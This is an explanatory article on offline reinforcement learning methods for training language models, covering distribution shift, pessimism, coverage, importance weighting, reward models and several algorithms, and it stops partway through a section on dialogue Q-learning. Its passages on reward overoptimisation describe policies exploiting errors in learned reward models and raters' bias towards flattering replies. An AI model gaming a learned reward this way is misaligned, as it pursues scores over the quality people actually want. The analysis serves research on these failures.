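# Offline reinforcement learning methods applied to language model training

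## What offline reinforcement learning is and why it goes wrong

Offline reinforcement learning methods train a decision-making system from a fixed set of recorded decisions and their outcomes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. In offline reinforcement learning, the system can't try actions during training and learns only from existing records, such as a hospital's treatment histories, a robot's past attempts at grasping or a company's archive of support chats. The aim is still a system that decides better than the people or machines whose decisions were recorded.

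For a language model, the logged data consists of prompts and replies, with some sign of how good each reply was, such as a rating, a completed sale, a correct answer, or a person's choice between two replies. The policy is the rule that gives each possible next word or reply a probability, which here is the model itself. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the logged replies, which may be people, older models or a mixture of the two.

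The appeal of offline reinforcement learning is largely practical. In their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give the example of a shop's chatbot that tries to persuade visitors to buy. Letting it practise on live customers is expensive, but human sales staff already hold such conversations and the shop can record them. To do better than the staff, however, the chatbot must at some point say something they would not have said, and the recordings hold little evidence of what happens next. This difference between the replies in the logged data and those the trained policy produces is called distribution shift, and it causes most of the problems in offline reinforcement learning.

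### Text generation as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning describes a task in terms of states, actions and rewards. A state is the situation the policy faces, an action is what the policy does in that state, and a reward is a number it receives afterward. If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the task is a Markov decision process. Text generation can be described this way in three different ways, and papers often switch between them.

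In the finest-grained version, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and each action adds one token to the end, so the current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state. *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al., 2024) sets out this token-level process. When people judge only finished replies, a 200-token answer amounts to 200 decisions with one reward at the end.

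In a conversation, it can be more natural to treat each utterance as one action. The state is the conversation so far, and the next state depends on the other person's reply, which the policy does not control. *ArCHer* (Zhou et al., 2024), which presents a method for training models over many turns, constructs an equivalent token-level problem that spans the whole conversation. But ten utterances of 50 tokens make ten decisions at the utterance level and 500 at the token level, and the longer the chain of decisions, the harder it is to work out which one earned the reward.

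The coarsest version treats a whole reply as a single choice. The policy receives a prompt, picks a reply and gets a reward, and the episode ends. This setup is called a contextual bandit. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a theory of training on preferences. The central problem is also easiest to see in this setup.

### Values, the Bellman equation and bootstrapping

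The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t.

Suppose a support chatbot earns a reward of 1 for solving the customer's problem and 0 otherwise. From a certain point in the chat, its policy succeeds 40% of the time, so the value of that state, meaning the expected future reward from it, is 0.40. If the chatbot asks for the error message at that point and then carries on as usual, it succeeds 55% of the time, so the Q-value of asking, meaning the expected future reward after that action, is 0.55. The advantage of asking is the Q-value minus the value, or 0.15. Shifting probability towards actions with positive advantage improves the policy. Some training code computes a separate advantage for each token, and some computes one for the whole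 reply and copies it to every token (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

The Bellman equation ties together the Q-values of successive moments:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that follows, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and E means the average over both. An action is worth what it brings now plus the discounted worth of what the policy does next. For the best possible policy, a maximum replaces the average over next actions:

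Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Q-learning is the method of fitting a network to this second equation.

Either equation can be turned into a training procedure that computes the right-hand side for one logged step, using the network's current estimate for the next state, and trains the network to output the result for Q(s, a). This is called bootstrapping. The network learns from its own estimates for later states, so an update does not require the final outcome. Bootstrapping can also combine parts of different records. If one logged chat gets from a confused customer to a clear error report and then breaks off, and another starts from the same report and ends in success, the opening of the first chat can receive credit for the success in the second.

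The drawback is that each round of fitting uses targets computed from the previous round's output, so errors become part of the training targets. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a review of the theory by Jiang and Xie (2025), describes a 1996 result in which this kind of fitting diverges even with infinite data and a model that can represent the true Q-values exactly. This can happen because such a model may still be unable to represent the intermediate targets.

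### Offline, off-policy and online training

In online training, the current policy generates replies, a person or program scores them, and the scores are used to update the policy. Off-policy methods can also learn from replies that a different policy produced, such as an earlier version of the same model, but they normally keep collecting new replies during training. Offline training uses only a fixed dataset collected before training begins, and the policy is deployed only after training ends.

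Any off-policy algorithm becomes an offline one if it collects no new data, and sometimes that works well enough. Levine and colleagues cite a robot system that used Q-learning to learn effective grasping from about 500,000 logged attempts, though further live practice improved it considerably.

Logged data are often not enough to train a good policy, even by plain imitation. Suppose the data give the ideal action for every recorded state, and a policy trained to copy those actions errs with a small probability ε on similar states. Over H steps, the best possible guarantee on the number of mistakes grows as H²ε, because an early mistake can lead to states unlike those in the data, where the error rate ε no longer applies and more mistakes follow. If the learner can visit the states its own policy reaches and collect the ideal actions there, the guarantee improves to Hε. For a 200-token reply,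 H²ε is 200 times as large as Hε.

### Why the maximum favours untested actions

Imitation reaches unfamiliar states by accident. A method that maximises estimated value heads towards unfamiliar actions systematically, and a small calculation shows how.

Suppose a policy must choose among eleven replies to a prompt. One appears so often in the logged data that its value is known to be exactly 1. The other ten hardly appear. Their true value is 0, but their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, yet the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, a figure from Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper on the "optimizer's curse" that Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Each estimate has an 84.1% chance of staying below 1, so the chance that all ten do is 0.841 to the tenth power,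 or about 18%. In the other 82% of cases, a rarely logged reply looks best, and a policy that picks it gets a value of 0 instead of 1.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that errors from any source, not just random noise, cause overestimation. If m actions have equal true value, and the errors in their estimates average to zero with a mean square of C, the largest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). In Atari video games, they found that a standard deep Q-learning system sometimes overestimated future rewards enormously, and that its scores dropped when the overestimates began. When they used one set of network weights to choose the action and another to value it, the overestimates shrank and play improved.

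During training, the states in the Bellman equation come from the logged data, but the next action a′ comes from the new policy, which favours actions whose values the network overestimates. Through bootstrapping, the inflated value enters the target for the previous step, and then the targets for earlier steps. Several methods for language models, including implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), try to keep actions that are absent from the data out of the targets altogether.

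In online training, the policy tries the overrated reply, receives a poor reward, and the estimate comes down. In offline training, the policy can't try the reply, so nothing corrects the estimate. Levine and colleagues show the result for a simulated running robot trained on fixed data, whose real performance first rises and then collapses as training continues. The collapse resembles ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises the quirks of a small data set, but larger data sets did not generally prevent it.

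### Pessimism

The main remedy in offline reinforcement learning is pessimism, which means lowering an action's estimated value more when there is less evidence about it. In the example, if we subtract two standard deviations from each untested estimate, an untested reply needs a raw estimate above 3 to beat the well-tested one. The probability of this is 0.13% for a single reply and about 1% for at least one of the ten. The policy's average true reward rises from 0.18 to 0.99.

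Jiang and Xie set out the general argument behind the arithmetic for the bandit case. The method gives every reply a lower bound that its true worth almost certainly exceeds, then chooses the reply with the highest bound. The chosen reply is worth at least its own bound, which is at least as high as the bound of the truly best reply. So the loss is no more than the gap between the best reply's true worth and its lower bound. Errors on all the other replies do not affect this guarantee, provided the bounds hold.

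Pessimism can make the policy reject good replies. If one of the rare replies were really worth 2, its estimate would fall short of the required 3 about 84% of the time, and the policy would usually pass over a reply twice as good as the one it chose. The right margin also depends on the number of candidates. With 1,000 untested replies instead of ten, at least one clears the two-standard-deviation margin about 74% of the time, and a language model chooses among vastly more possible replies than that. Similar replies tend to get similar estimates, so their errors are probably positively correlated, which Smith and Winkler's analysis implies would reduce the effect. Still, a margin that is safe for a short list doesn't protect a search over all possible text.

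### Coverage, and how small differences compound

How far a policy's estimated worth deserves trust depends on coverage: how well the logged data represent the replies that policy would produce. Theorists summarise it in a coverage coefficient. For each reply, divide the policy's probability of giving it by its probability in the data, then average this ratio over the replies the policy gives:

C(π) = E[π(reply | prompt) / π_data(reply | prompt)], with replies drawn from π

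A policy identical to the behaviour policy scores 1. A policy that always gives a reply that makes up 1% of the logged replies scores 100, and only 1% of the data is directly relevant to it. Huang and colleagues use this average. Rashidinejad and colleagues, in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), use a stricter measure, the largest such ratio over all states and actions.

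A pessimistic method needs data that covers one good policy, whereas a plain maximiser needs data that covers every candidate. Suppose a competent reply makes up half the logged replies to a prompt, and another reply appears once in a million. A policy that always gives the competent reply has a coefficient of 2, and one that always gives the rare reply has a coefficient of 1,000,000. A plain maximiser might choose either, because the rare reply's estimated value may be too high by chance, so the maximiser's guarantee depends on the worst coefficient among all candidate policies. A pessimistic method's guarantee depends only on the coefficient of the policy one wants to match. In the theorems that Jiang and Xie review, the shortfall shrinks roughly as √(C/n), where C is the relevant coefficient and n is the amount of data, so the plain maximiser here would need 500,000 times as much data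 for the same guarantee. If the best policy has poor coverage, the pessimistic guarantee still holds against the best policy that has good coverage.

In text, these ratios grow quickly with the length of the reply. Suppose the new policy gives each token 1.05 times its probability under the behaviour policy, for example 42% instead of 40%. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so over 200 tokens the ratio reaches 1.05^200, or about 17,000. Jiang and Xie call the general problem the curse of horizon. It appears most directly in importance sampling, which estimates a new policy's reward by weighting each logged reply by its probability ratio. In Jiang and Xie's bound, the data needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to the largest possible ratio. The estimate stays usable for policies very close to the behaviour policy, since a ratio of 1.005 per token compounds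 to only about 2.7 over 200 tokens.

In many control problems, different routes lead to the same state. A robot arm can reach the same position in many ways, so the data need only cover each position and movement, not every complete route. In token-by-token text generation, the state is the entire text so far, so two different texts never arrive at the same state. The possible texts form a tree, and Jiang and Xie note that for a tree with A actions at each of H steps, no data set can bring the all-policy coefficient below A^H. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 200 steps, that number has 940 digits. Learning is still possible because networks generalise from one text to similar ones. Refined versions of the coefficient account for this and require only that the data cover the features the model uses to tell texts apart. How well networks generalise outside the logged data has to be tested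 by experiment.

### Reward models, KL divergence and overoptimisation

A freshly generated reply has no reward until someone judges it, and asking a person every time is slow. A reward model stands in: a network trained on human or AI judgements to score replies. Usually the judgements are choices between two replies to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model turns choices into scores. It assumes that each reply has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring reply a to reply b depends only on the difference:

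P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

A reply that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model first learns to imitate example replies, then produces the pairs that people compare, and finally trains against the reward model fitted to those comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs.

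RLHF normally subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a fixed model that is usually the one from the imitation stage. The penalty is the KL divergence, the average log-probability ratio between two policies:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(reply | prompt) − log π_ref(reply | prompt)], with replies drawn from π

Training then maximises the expected score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, which is 0 when the two policies are identical. A larger β penalises departures more heavily. Because the penalty uses a logarithm, it stays modest even when probabilities change a lot. For example, a 200-token reply whose probability has risen about 17,000-fold has a log ratio of only 9.8. The penalty measures distance from the reference model, which is the same as distance from the logged data only if the reference model wrote the logged replies.

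Overoptimisation occurs when a policy's score from a learned reward model keeps rising while its quality, as people judge it, levels off or falls. Experiments have measured this pattern in detail. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute it to the reward model being trained on replies from the starting model. As the policy trains, its replies resemble those less, and the reward model's scores for them become inaccurate.

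### Is overoptimisation the same fault?

Several papers link reward overoptimisation in language models to distribution shift in offline reinforcement learning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, equates a reward model's inflated scores on unfamiliar replies with extrapolation error in offline reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) connects overoptimisation in DPO and similar methods to the same distribution shift. The parallel holds even for RLHF that generates new replies throughout training. People judged only the old replies, so the training is offline with respect to human judgement. A frozen reward model will keep overrating a reply however often the policy tries it.

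The match is incomplete. A reward model that scores whole replies involves no bootstrapping, so its errors do not enter its own training targets, and one of the causes of collapse in Q-learning is absent. A more serious difference is that a reward model can fail even with unlimited data, as Ackermann and colleagues show, whereas simple pessimism treats error as the result of scarce data. If no network of the chosen kind can match human preferences everywhere, training finds the best compromise for the starting model's replies. That compromise is generally the wrong one for the later policy's replies, and more comparisons of the original kind do not change it. A penalty based only on the number of comparisons would therefore shrink as data accumulated, while the error remained. Raters may also favour, say, long or flattering replies. The learned reward is then wrong even about well-covered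 replies, and no coverage coefficient will reveal the error.

Huang and colleagues ask whether overoptimisation occurs because the logged comparisons lack the necessary information or because current algorithms use it poorly. If the information is missing, only new judgements can help, but if the algorithms are at fault, a better training objective could succeed on the same data. They argue that the algorithms are at fault, citing what pessimism achieves in offline reinforcement learning when the data cover at least one good policy. Their guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the family of policies is rich enough to contain the right answer. Ackermann and colleagues reach their less hopeful result by dropping an assumption of the second kind, so which result better describes practice depends largely on how closely real reward models and policies satisfy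 that assumption.

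## Preparing the logged data and imitating its better part

Before choosing an algorithm, a team with logged data has to decide what counts as one action, where the reward comes from and which records to discard. It also needs to know whether the logs include each reply's probability at the time it was written. The simplest methods then train the model to imitate the better-rewarded part of the data.

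### Actions, rewards and records

The unit treated as an action should usually match the unit that is scored. If the records hold one score per reply, treating the whole reply as one action loses little, and any program that scores finished text can supply the reward. In *Leftover Lunch*, Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained a Reddit chatbot this way on the sum of five scores, for fluency, safety, engagement, likely upvotes and variety of wording. If the records score separate steps, such as the lines of a mathematical solution, a whole-reply method adds the scores together and loses the information about which step earned which score, as *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) points out.

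The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts rewards by source: a reward model, a rule or test (a correct final answer, code that runs), or a language model acting as judge. In a live product, users' reactions are another source. A passed test is hard to dispute, but many tasks have no test. A reward model can score any record, but its errors then become part of the training data.

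Some filtering needs no reward. *Harness-Search* (2026) trains search agents on recordings of GPT-5.5. It dropped malformed replies, failed tool calls and replies that broke the system's rules, without consulting the correct answers, which left 1,132 examples from 181 queries. Baheti and colleagues removed about 20,000 training examples whose replies stopped abruptly at a colon, as in "Here are some options:". The raw records are worth keeping, because filtering by content leaves a biased sample of what the behaviour policy produced, and some methods can learn from the failures.

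If a language model wrote the replies, the log should include the probability it gave each token when it generated them. Recomputing these probabilities later can give different numbers. *PipelineRL* (2025) lists the usual causes: updated weights, reduced numerical precision, and differences between the generation and training software. Human-written replies have no such probabilities, so a method must estimate them or do without them.

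### Importance weights and effective sample size

If the log records each reply's probability under the behaviour policy, a short calculation shows whether the data can support a proposed policy. The calculation uses each reply's importance weight w, which is its probability under the proposed policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy.

Suppose a log holds 100 replies to the same complaint: 80 apologies, 15 requests for details and 5 offers of a refund, exactly in line with the behaviour policy's probabilities. The proposed policy would apologise 40% of the time, ask for details 20% of the time and offer a refund 40% of the time. The weights are then 0.5 for each apology, 1.33 for each request and 8 for each refund offer, and five records carry 40% of the total weight. The effective sample size, which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) applies to language model training, measures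 this imbalance:

ESS = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

The effective sample size here is 100² / 366.7, or about 27. The 100 records are roughly as informative about the new policy as 27 of its own replies would be. Dividing the number of records by the coverage coefficient, 3.67, gives the same result. A policy that offered refunds 90% of the time and split the rest evenly would have an effective sample size of about 6.

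The effective sample size falls quickly as replies get longer. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives an upper limit of n / e^KL, where n is the number of records and KL is the divergence of the new policy from the behaviour policy. If the new policy's typical reply is 17,000 times as likely as it was under the behaviour policy, as in the earlier 200-token example, 50,000 logged replies have an effective sample size of at most about three.

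The check can also miss a problem. Suppose someone had filtered out the refund offers, leaving a log of 84 apologies and 16 requests. The effective sample size would be 81, which looks healthy, but the log would contain no examples of the reply the new policy gives 40% of the time. The gap would show up in the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0.63 here.

The minimum acceptable effective sample size depends on the purpose. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of offline reinforcement learning for stroke treatment, cites a rule of thumb of at least 10% of the records for estimating a policy's value. Its own data on 44,894 patients gave an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21%. Training may need a stricter limit. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), weighted updates to a small language model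 began to go wrong when the effective sample size fell below half the actual sample size.

A common remedy is to cap large weights. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) instead raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1, using the largest power that reaches a target effective sample size. In the refund example, a power of 0.5 increases the effective sample size from 27 to 77. But the reweighted data then represent a policy that offers refunds 16% of the time instead of 40%. The estimate is steadier because this policy is closer to the old one.

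### Filtered fine-tuning

The simplest way to use rewards is to fine-tune only on the high-reward replies. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning corresponds to behaviour cloning in reinforcement learning, according to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Filtering adds a reward signal, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) uses an argument from earlier work to show that the result is a cautious form of reinforcement learning.

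The new policy's expected reward equals the average of w × R over the logged data, where R is a reply's reward. For any positive w, w is at least 1 + log w, with equality when w = 1. So if no reward is negative:

expected reward ≥ E[R · (1 + log π(reply) − log π_data(reply))], with replies drawn from the logged data

Training can change only the log π term, so raising this lower bound means maximising the reward-weighted log-likelihood of the logged replies. When every reward is 0 or 1, this is fine-tuning on the successful replies. The bound is exact when the policy matches the behaviour policy and loosens as they diverge. For instance, an importance weight of 8 contributes only 3.08 to the bound. Filtered fine-tuning therefore gains little from moving the policy far from the data, which makes it stable but limits how much it can improve.

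It also favours easy prompts. If a model attempts each problem 16 times, a problem it solves 15 times supplies 15 training examples, while a problem it solves once supplies one. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) corrects for this kind of imbalance by weighting each correct solution by one minus the model's current success rate on that problem. A problem the model solves 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.1, and one it solves 20% of the time gets 0.8.

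Filtered fine-tuning remains in use, often as preparation for online training. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, fine-tunes in rounds on recordings that passed a check. Each round adds new recordings but restarts from the same base model to avoid accumulating drift. *CUA-Master* then uses online reinforcement learning to get past the plateau that fine-tuning reaches. *Agent Q* (2024) also found that filtered fine-tuning tended to perform worse than reinforcement learning, particularly on reasoning.

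If online training comes next, the best offline result may not be the right target. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a range of reweighted fine-tuning objectives on logic puzzles, each followed by online training, and warns that an offline advantage may not carry over. *TailSFT* (2026) designs its filter for the later online stage and reports significantly better results than standard fine-tuning.

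### Advantage-weighted regression

A filter gives every reply it keeps the same weight, whether barely acceptable or excellent. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), developed for simulated robots and characters, instead multiplies each example's log-likelihood by exp(A/β), where A is the advantage and β is a temperature that controls how sharply the weights differ.

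The formula comes from a KL-regularised objective. For a given prompt, we look for the policy that maximises the expected advantage minus β times its KL divergence from the behaviour policy. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing, so this quantity must be the same for every reply:

A(reply) − β · log(π(reply) / π_data(reply))

Solving for π gives the best policy:

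π*(reply) = π_data(reply) · exp(A(reply)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The next step is to fit the language model to π* by minimising KL(π* ‖ π), which amounts to maximising the average of log π over replies drawn from π*. Nobody has such replies, but π* is just a reweighted version of the behaviour policy, so weighted logged replies can stand in for them:

maximise E[exp(A(reply)/β) · log π(reply)], with replies drawn from the logged data

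Peng and colleagues drop the normalizing constant Z, which affects how much each prompt counts in training but not which policy is best for that prompt. The method doesn't need recorded probabilities for the replies, because common replies already appear more often in the data.

If three replies have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and their average reward in the data is 0.35, the value to subtract is 0.35.

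| Reply | Share of data | Advantage | Weight at β = 0.5 | New probability | Weight at β = 0.1 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | −0.35 | 0.50 | 18% | 0.03 | 0.01% |
| B | 30% | 0.15 | 1.35 | 29% | 4.5 | 1% |
| C | 20% | 0.65 | 3.67 | 53% | 665 | 99% |

The expected reward rises from 0.35 to 0.68 at the higher temperature and to 0.99 at the lower one. A fourth reply that never appears in the data would stay at zero at either temperature, however good it was, because the formula multiplies each reply's share of the logged data. The network may still generalise to new replies, but training never searches for the reply with the highest estimated value. This removes the main way that training comes to favour untested replies with overestimated values.

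Errors in scoring logged replies still affect training, and the exponential magnifies them. If a reward model overrates a reply by 0.2, the reply's weight grows by a factor of 1.5 at β = 0.5 and 7.4 at β = 0.1. Large weights also make training unstable. At β = 0.1, ten logged replies in the proportions above have an effective sample size of about 2, and a batch that contains reply C produces a far larger update than one that doesn't. Peng and colleagues capped the weights because occasional large ones made the updates explode. In the example, a cap of 20 would bring reply C down from 99% to about 75%.

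In tests on fixed data sets, each with a million steps of simulated movement, the method matched or beat the policies that had produced the data. It did about as well as more complicated methods built for offline use.

Neither filtering nor advantage weighting can deliberately combine the good parts of different conversations. A filter on final outcomes would delete the support chat from the earlier example, which broke off after reaching a clear error report. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (2021) explains that advantage-weighted regression values an action by what happens if the behaviour policy continues afterwards. If the recorded staff solve 30% of clear error reports, producing one is worth 0.30, even if some of them used a follow-up that works 90% of the time. Peng and colleagues' version bootstraps to some extent, so credit can pass between records, but its values still reflect the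 average continuation. Crediting the opening with the best recorded follow-up requires a learned Q-value, which ILQL uses.

### Learning without ratings or recorded probabilities

*Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (Pang and He, 2020) introduces GOLD, a method for learning from human-written summaries, questions and translations that have neither ratings nor recorded probabilities. GOLD treats each token as an action and the unknown behaviour policy as a constant, so a token's importance weight is the model's current probability for it, with a floor to keep the weight from vanishing. A token at 90% gets nine times the weight of a token at 10%. GOLD multiplies this weight by an estimated return, which in the best versions comes from the probabilities that a conventionally trained model gives to the next few tokens.

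Training therefore concentrates on wording the model already finds likely, nearly the reverse of *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*. When the task was to write questions about a passage, human judges preferred GOLD's output in 38.0% of cases and ordinary fine-tuning's in 28.5%. But GOLD also made the model narrower. Perplexity on unseen human-written questions, a measure of how poorly the model predicts them, rose from 5.96 to 7.67. Pang and He argue that this is acceptable when a task needs only one good output, but creative writing would suffer.

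Advantage-leftover-lunch, the method of Baheti and colleagues, needs one score per reply. It first fine-tunes a reference model on the data, then trains a small add-on network to predict the reference model's reward on each prompt. A reply's advantage is its score minus that prediction. The method discards replies with negative advantage and weights the rest by their advantage and by a clipped importance weight, which uses the reference model in place of the unknown behaviour policy.

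In the Reddit experiment, this filter dropped about 48% of a training set of heavily downvoted comments. Models trained on the remainder reached a total score of 3.18 out of 5, compared with 3.28 for the best model trained on upvoted comments. But the same five scoring programs supplied both the training rewards and the test results, so some of the gain may come from exploiting their errors. In a separate experiment with a general assistant, human judges compared each model's replies with the preferred replies in the test data. On helpfulness, advantage-leftover-lunch won 53.5% of the time and DPO won 47.8%. Each model was judged in fewer than 140 comparisons.

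### Direct reward optimisation

Discarding poor replies wastes what they could teach. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, use every rated reply, good or bad, without needing pairs or the behaviour policy's probabilities. Their method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), starts from the same kind of KL-regularised solution as advantage-weighted regression, but measures departure from a reference model. Rearranged, the solution says that for every reply

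reward − V(prompt) = τ · log(π(reply) / π_ref(reply))

where τ plays the role of β and V is a value that depends only on the prompt. DRO trains the policy and a separate value network together to minimise the squared difference between the two sides.

If the reference model in the three-reply example matches the logged shares and τ is 0.5, the correct V is 0.51. Reply A, with a reward of 0, then has a target log ratio of −1.03, so its probability should fall to 36% of what it was, from 50% to 18%. Advantage weighting gave the same result, but here the bad reply has an explicit target. Because that target is finite, the loss does not keep driving the reply's probability toward zero. In theory, the same solution is correct whoever wrote the data, provided the data cover every reply the reference model could give.

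Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with scored replies, using T5 language models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They compared it with KTO, another method that learns from single good-or-bad labels, and used Google's PaLM 2 to judge the replies in five batches of 1,000 test prompts. DRO won 63.4% of comparisons with KTO at the smaller size and 57.5% at the larger. Against the starting model, it won 78.9% and 81.5%, respectively. In shorter runs, DRO beat the starting model 76.6% of the time when the policy and value had separate networks, but only 55.5% when they shared one.

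These results come from small models on a single data set, and the lead over KTO shrank as the model grew. PaLM 2 comparisons with the starting model also determined which checkpoint of each model to report, which may have inflated the win rates against the starting model.

### Tapered off-policy REINFORCE

A more direct way to use bad replies is to give them negative rewards. REINFORCE, an early policy-training method, raises or lowers the log-probability of each reply in proportion to its reward. This works in online training because the model stops producing a reply once it becomes improbable. In a fixed data set, the reply keeps appearing, and each further tenfold drop in its probability improves the objective by the same amount, without limit. Le Roux and colleagues show that continuing to lower the probability eventually ruins the model.

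Tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR) gives good replies full weight, as in filtered fine-tuning, and gives bad replies their importance weight, capped at 1. If a bad reply had a probability of 10% when it was logged and now has 1%, its weight is 0.1, so the downward push fades as the reply becomes less likely.

The main experiment trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 training problems, and a program scored each solution +1 if its final answer was correct and −1 otherwise. Each method then trained the model for one pass over this fixed set, with no KL penalty. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, mostly producing solutions with no readable answer. PPO, the usual algorithm for online RLHF, made little progress because it stops learning from a solution once that solution's probability has moved too far.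 DPO did better, and TOPR did best. Training with TOPR on correct solutions alone was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, TOPR almost doubled the original model's accuracy.

The balance between good and bad examples mattered as much as their number. Accuracy peaked when correct solutions made up 10–20% of the effective training weight, whether they made up 10% or 50% of the data. Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every reward can set this share. When half the solutions are correct, a baseline of 0.7 turns the rewards of +1 and −1 into 0.3 and −1.7, which gives the correct ones 15% of the weight. Choosing the examples worked slightly better than adjusting the baseline. Le Roux and colleagues also repeated the process over several rounds. Keeping only one correct solution per problem and filling the rest of the set with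 wrong ones raised GSM8K accuracy to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for random selection.

The training data in these experiments always came from the model as it was at the start of each round. Logs from people or other models would be harder to use, as Le Roux and colleagues acknowledge. If the trained model gives each token of someone else's bad reply 95% of the probability its author gave it, the importance weight for a 200-token reply is below 0.0001. The bad examples would then have almost no effect on training, and TOPR would reduce to filtered fine-tuning. The rewards were also reliable, since a program can check a final answer exactly, so the results don't show how well TOPR works when a learned reward makes errors.

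## Training a chatbot from recorded conversations

Casual conversation has no final answer for a program to check, so a chatbot trained on recorded conversations needs another source of reward. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) based its rewards on how people reacted to each reply. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) revised those rewards and repeated the experiment on a larger log. *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used recorded haggling, with the sale price as the reward. These systems rely on learned Q-values, so they needed a way to stop Q-learning from favouring strange text because it overestimated that text's value.

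### User reactions as reward

Jaques and colleagues trained more than 40 dialogue models on film dialogue and Reddit conversations, put them on a website and recorded people chatting with them. The behaviour policy was therefore a mixture of these models. Offline training let the researchers test each new bot before releasing it to the public. They justify this precaution by citing a Microsoft chatbot that became abusive within 24 hours of its release in 2016.

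The website had buttons for voting a reply up or down, but people seldom pressed them. The 2019 version instead computed seven rewards from the text and combined them with roughly equal weights:

- the sentiment of the user's next message, which a separate network estimated by predicting the emojis that would go with it
- a shift from negative to positive sentiment during the conversation
- laughter, counted as occurrences of "ha"
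- the number of words the user typed
- the length of the conversation
- similarity in meaning between the user's message and the bot's reply
- questions from the bot, with half a point for a question word and half for a question mark

The bot can collect the question reward whatever the user does. The other rewards depend at least partly on the user.

For the 2020 version, the researchers computed 30 candidate rewards and chose the eight that best matched the votes. They left out conversation length because upvoted replies did not score higher on it. They kept user sentiment and laughter, and also rewarded the bot for sounding cheerful and not repeating itself.

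### Q-learning with a language prior

Jaques and colleagues' Way Off-Policy learning treats each token as an action, chosen from a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. At the last token of a bot utterance, training adds the user's logged reply to the conversation, and the Bellman target uses the estimated values for the first token of the bot's next utterance. This lets credit pass from one turn to the next, but with a discount factor of 0.5 per token, a reward ten tokens away keeps only about a thousandth of its value.

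To keep the language natural, the method applies the usual KL penalty. The reference model is the pretrained dialogue model, p, and β, here written c, is set to 2. For each token, the method divides the reward by c and adds log p − log π. The log p term favours words that are likely in context, while the −log π term discourages the policy from putting all its probability on a few of them.

The version that did best in 2019 also replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation, using what Jaques and colleagues call a Ψ-function, a form of soft Q-learning:

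Ψ(s, a) = r(s, a)/c + log p(a | s) + γ · log Σ exp(Ψ(s′, a′))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens a′, and the policy gives each token a probability proportional to exp(Ψ). We can write Ψ as log p + q, where q is the token's estimated worth apart from how common it is. The last term then becomes γ · log Σ p(a′ | s′) · exp(q(s′, a′)). This limits overestimation because the pretrained model's probability weights each token's estimated worth.

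Suppose one token has a probability of 99.9% under the pretrained model and a q of 1, while another has a probability of 0.1% and a badly overestimated q of 3. An ordinary maximum over q would pass 3 back to the previous step. The soft version passes back 1.006 (before discounting), and the resulting policy picks the overestimated token only 0.7% of the time. The policy can still favor an unlikely token if its q is high enough, but here that q would have to exceed the other's by 6.9 for the policy to pick both tokens equally often.

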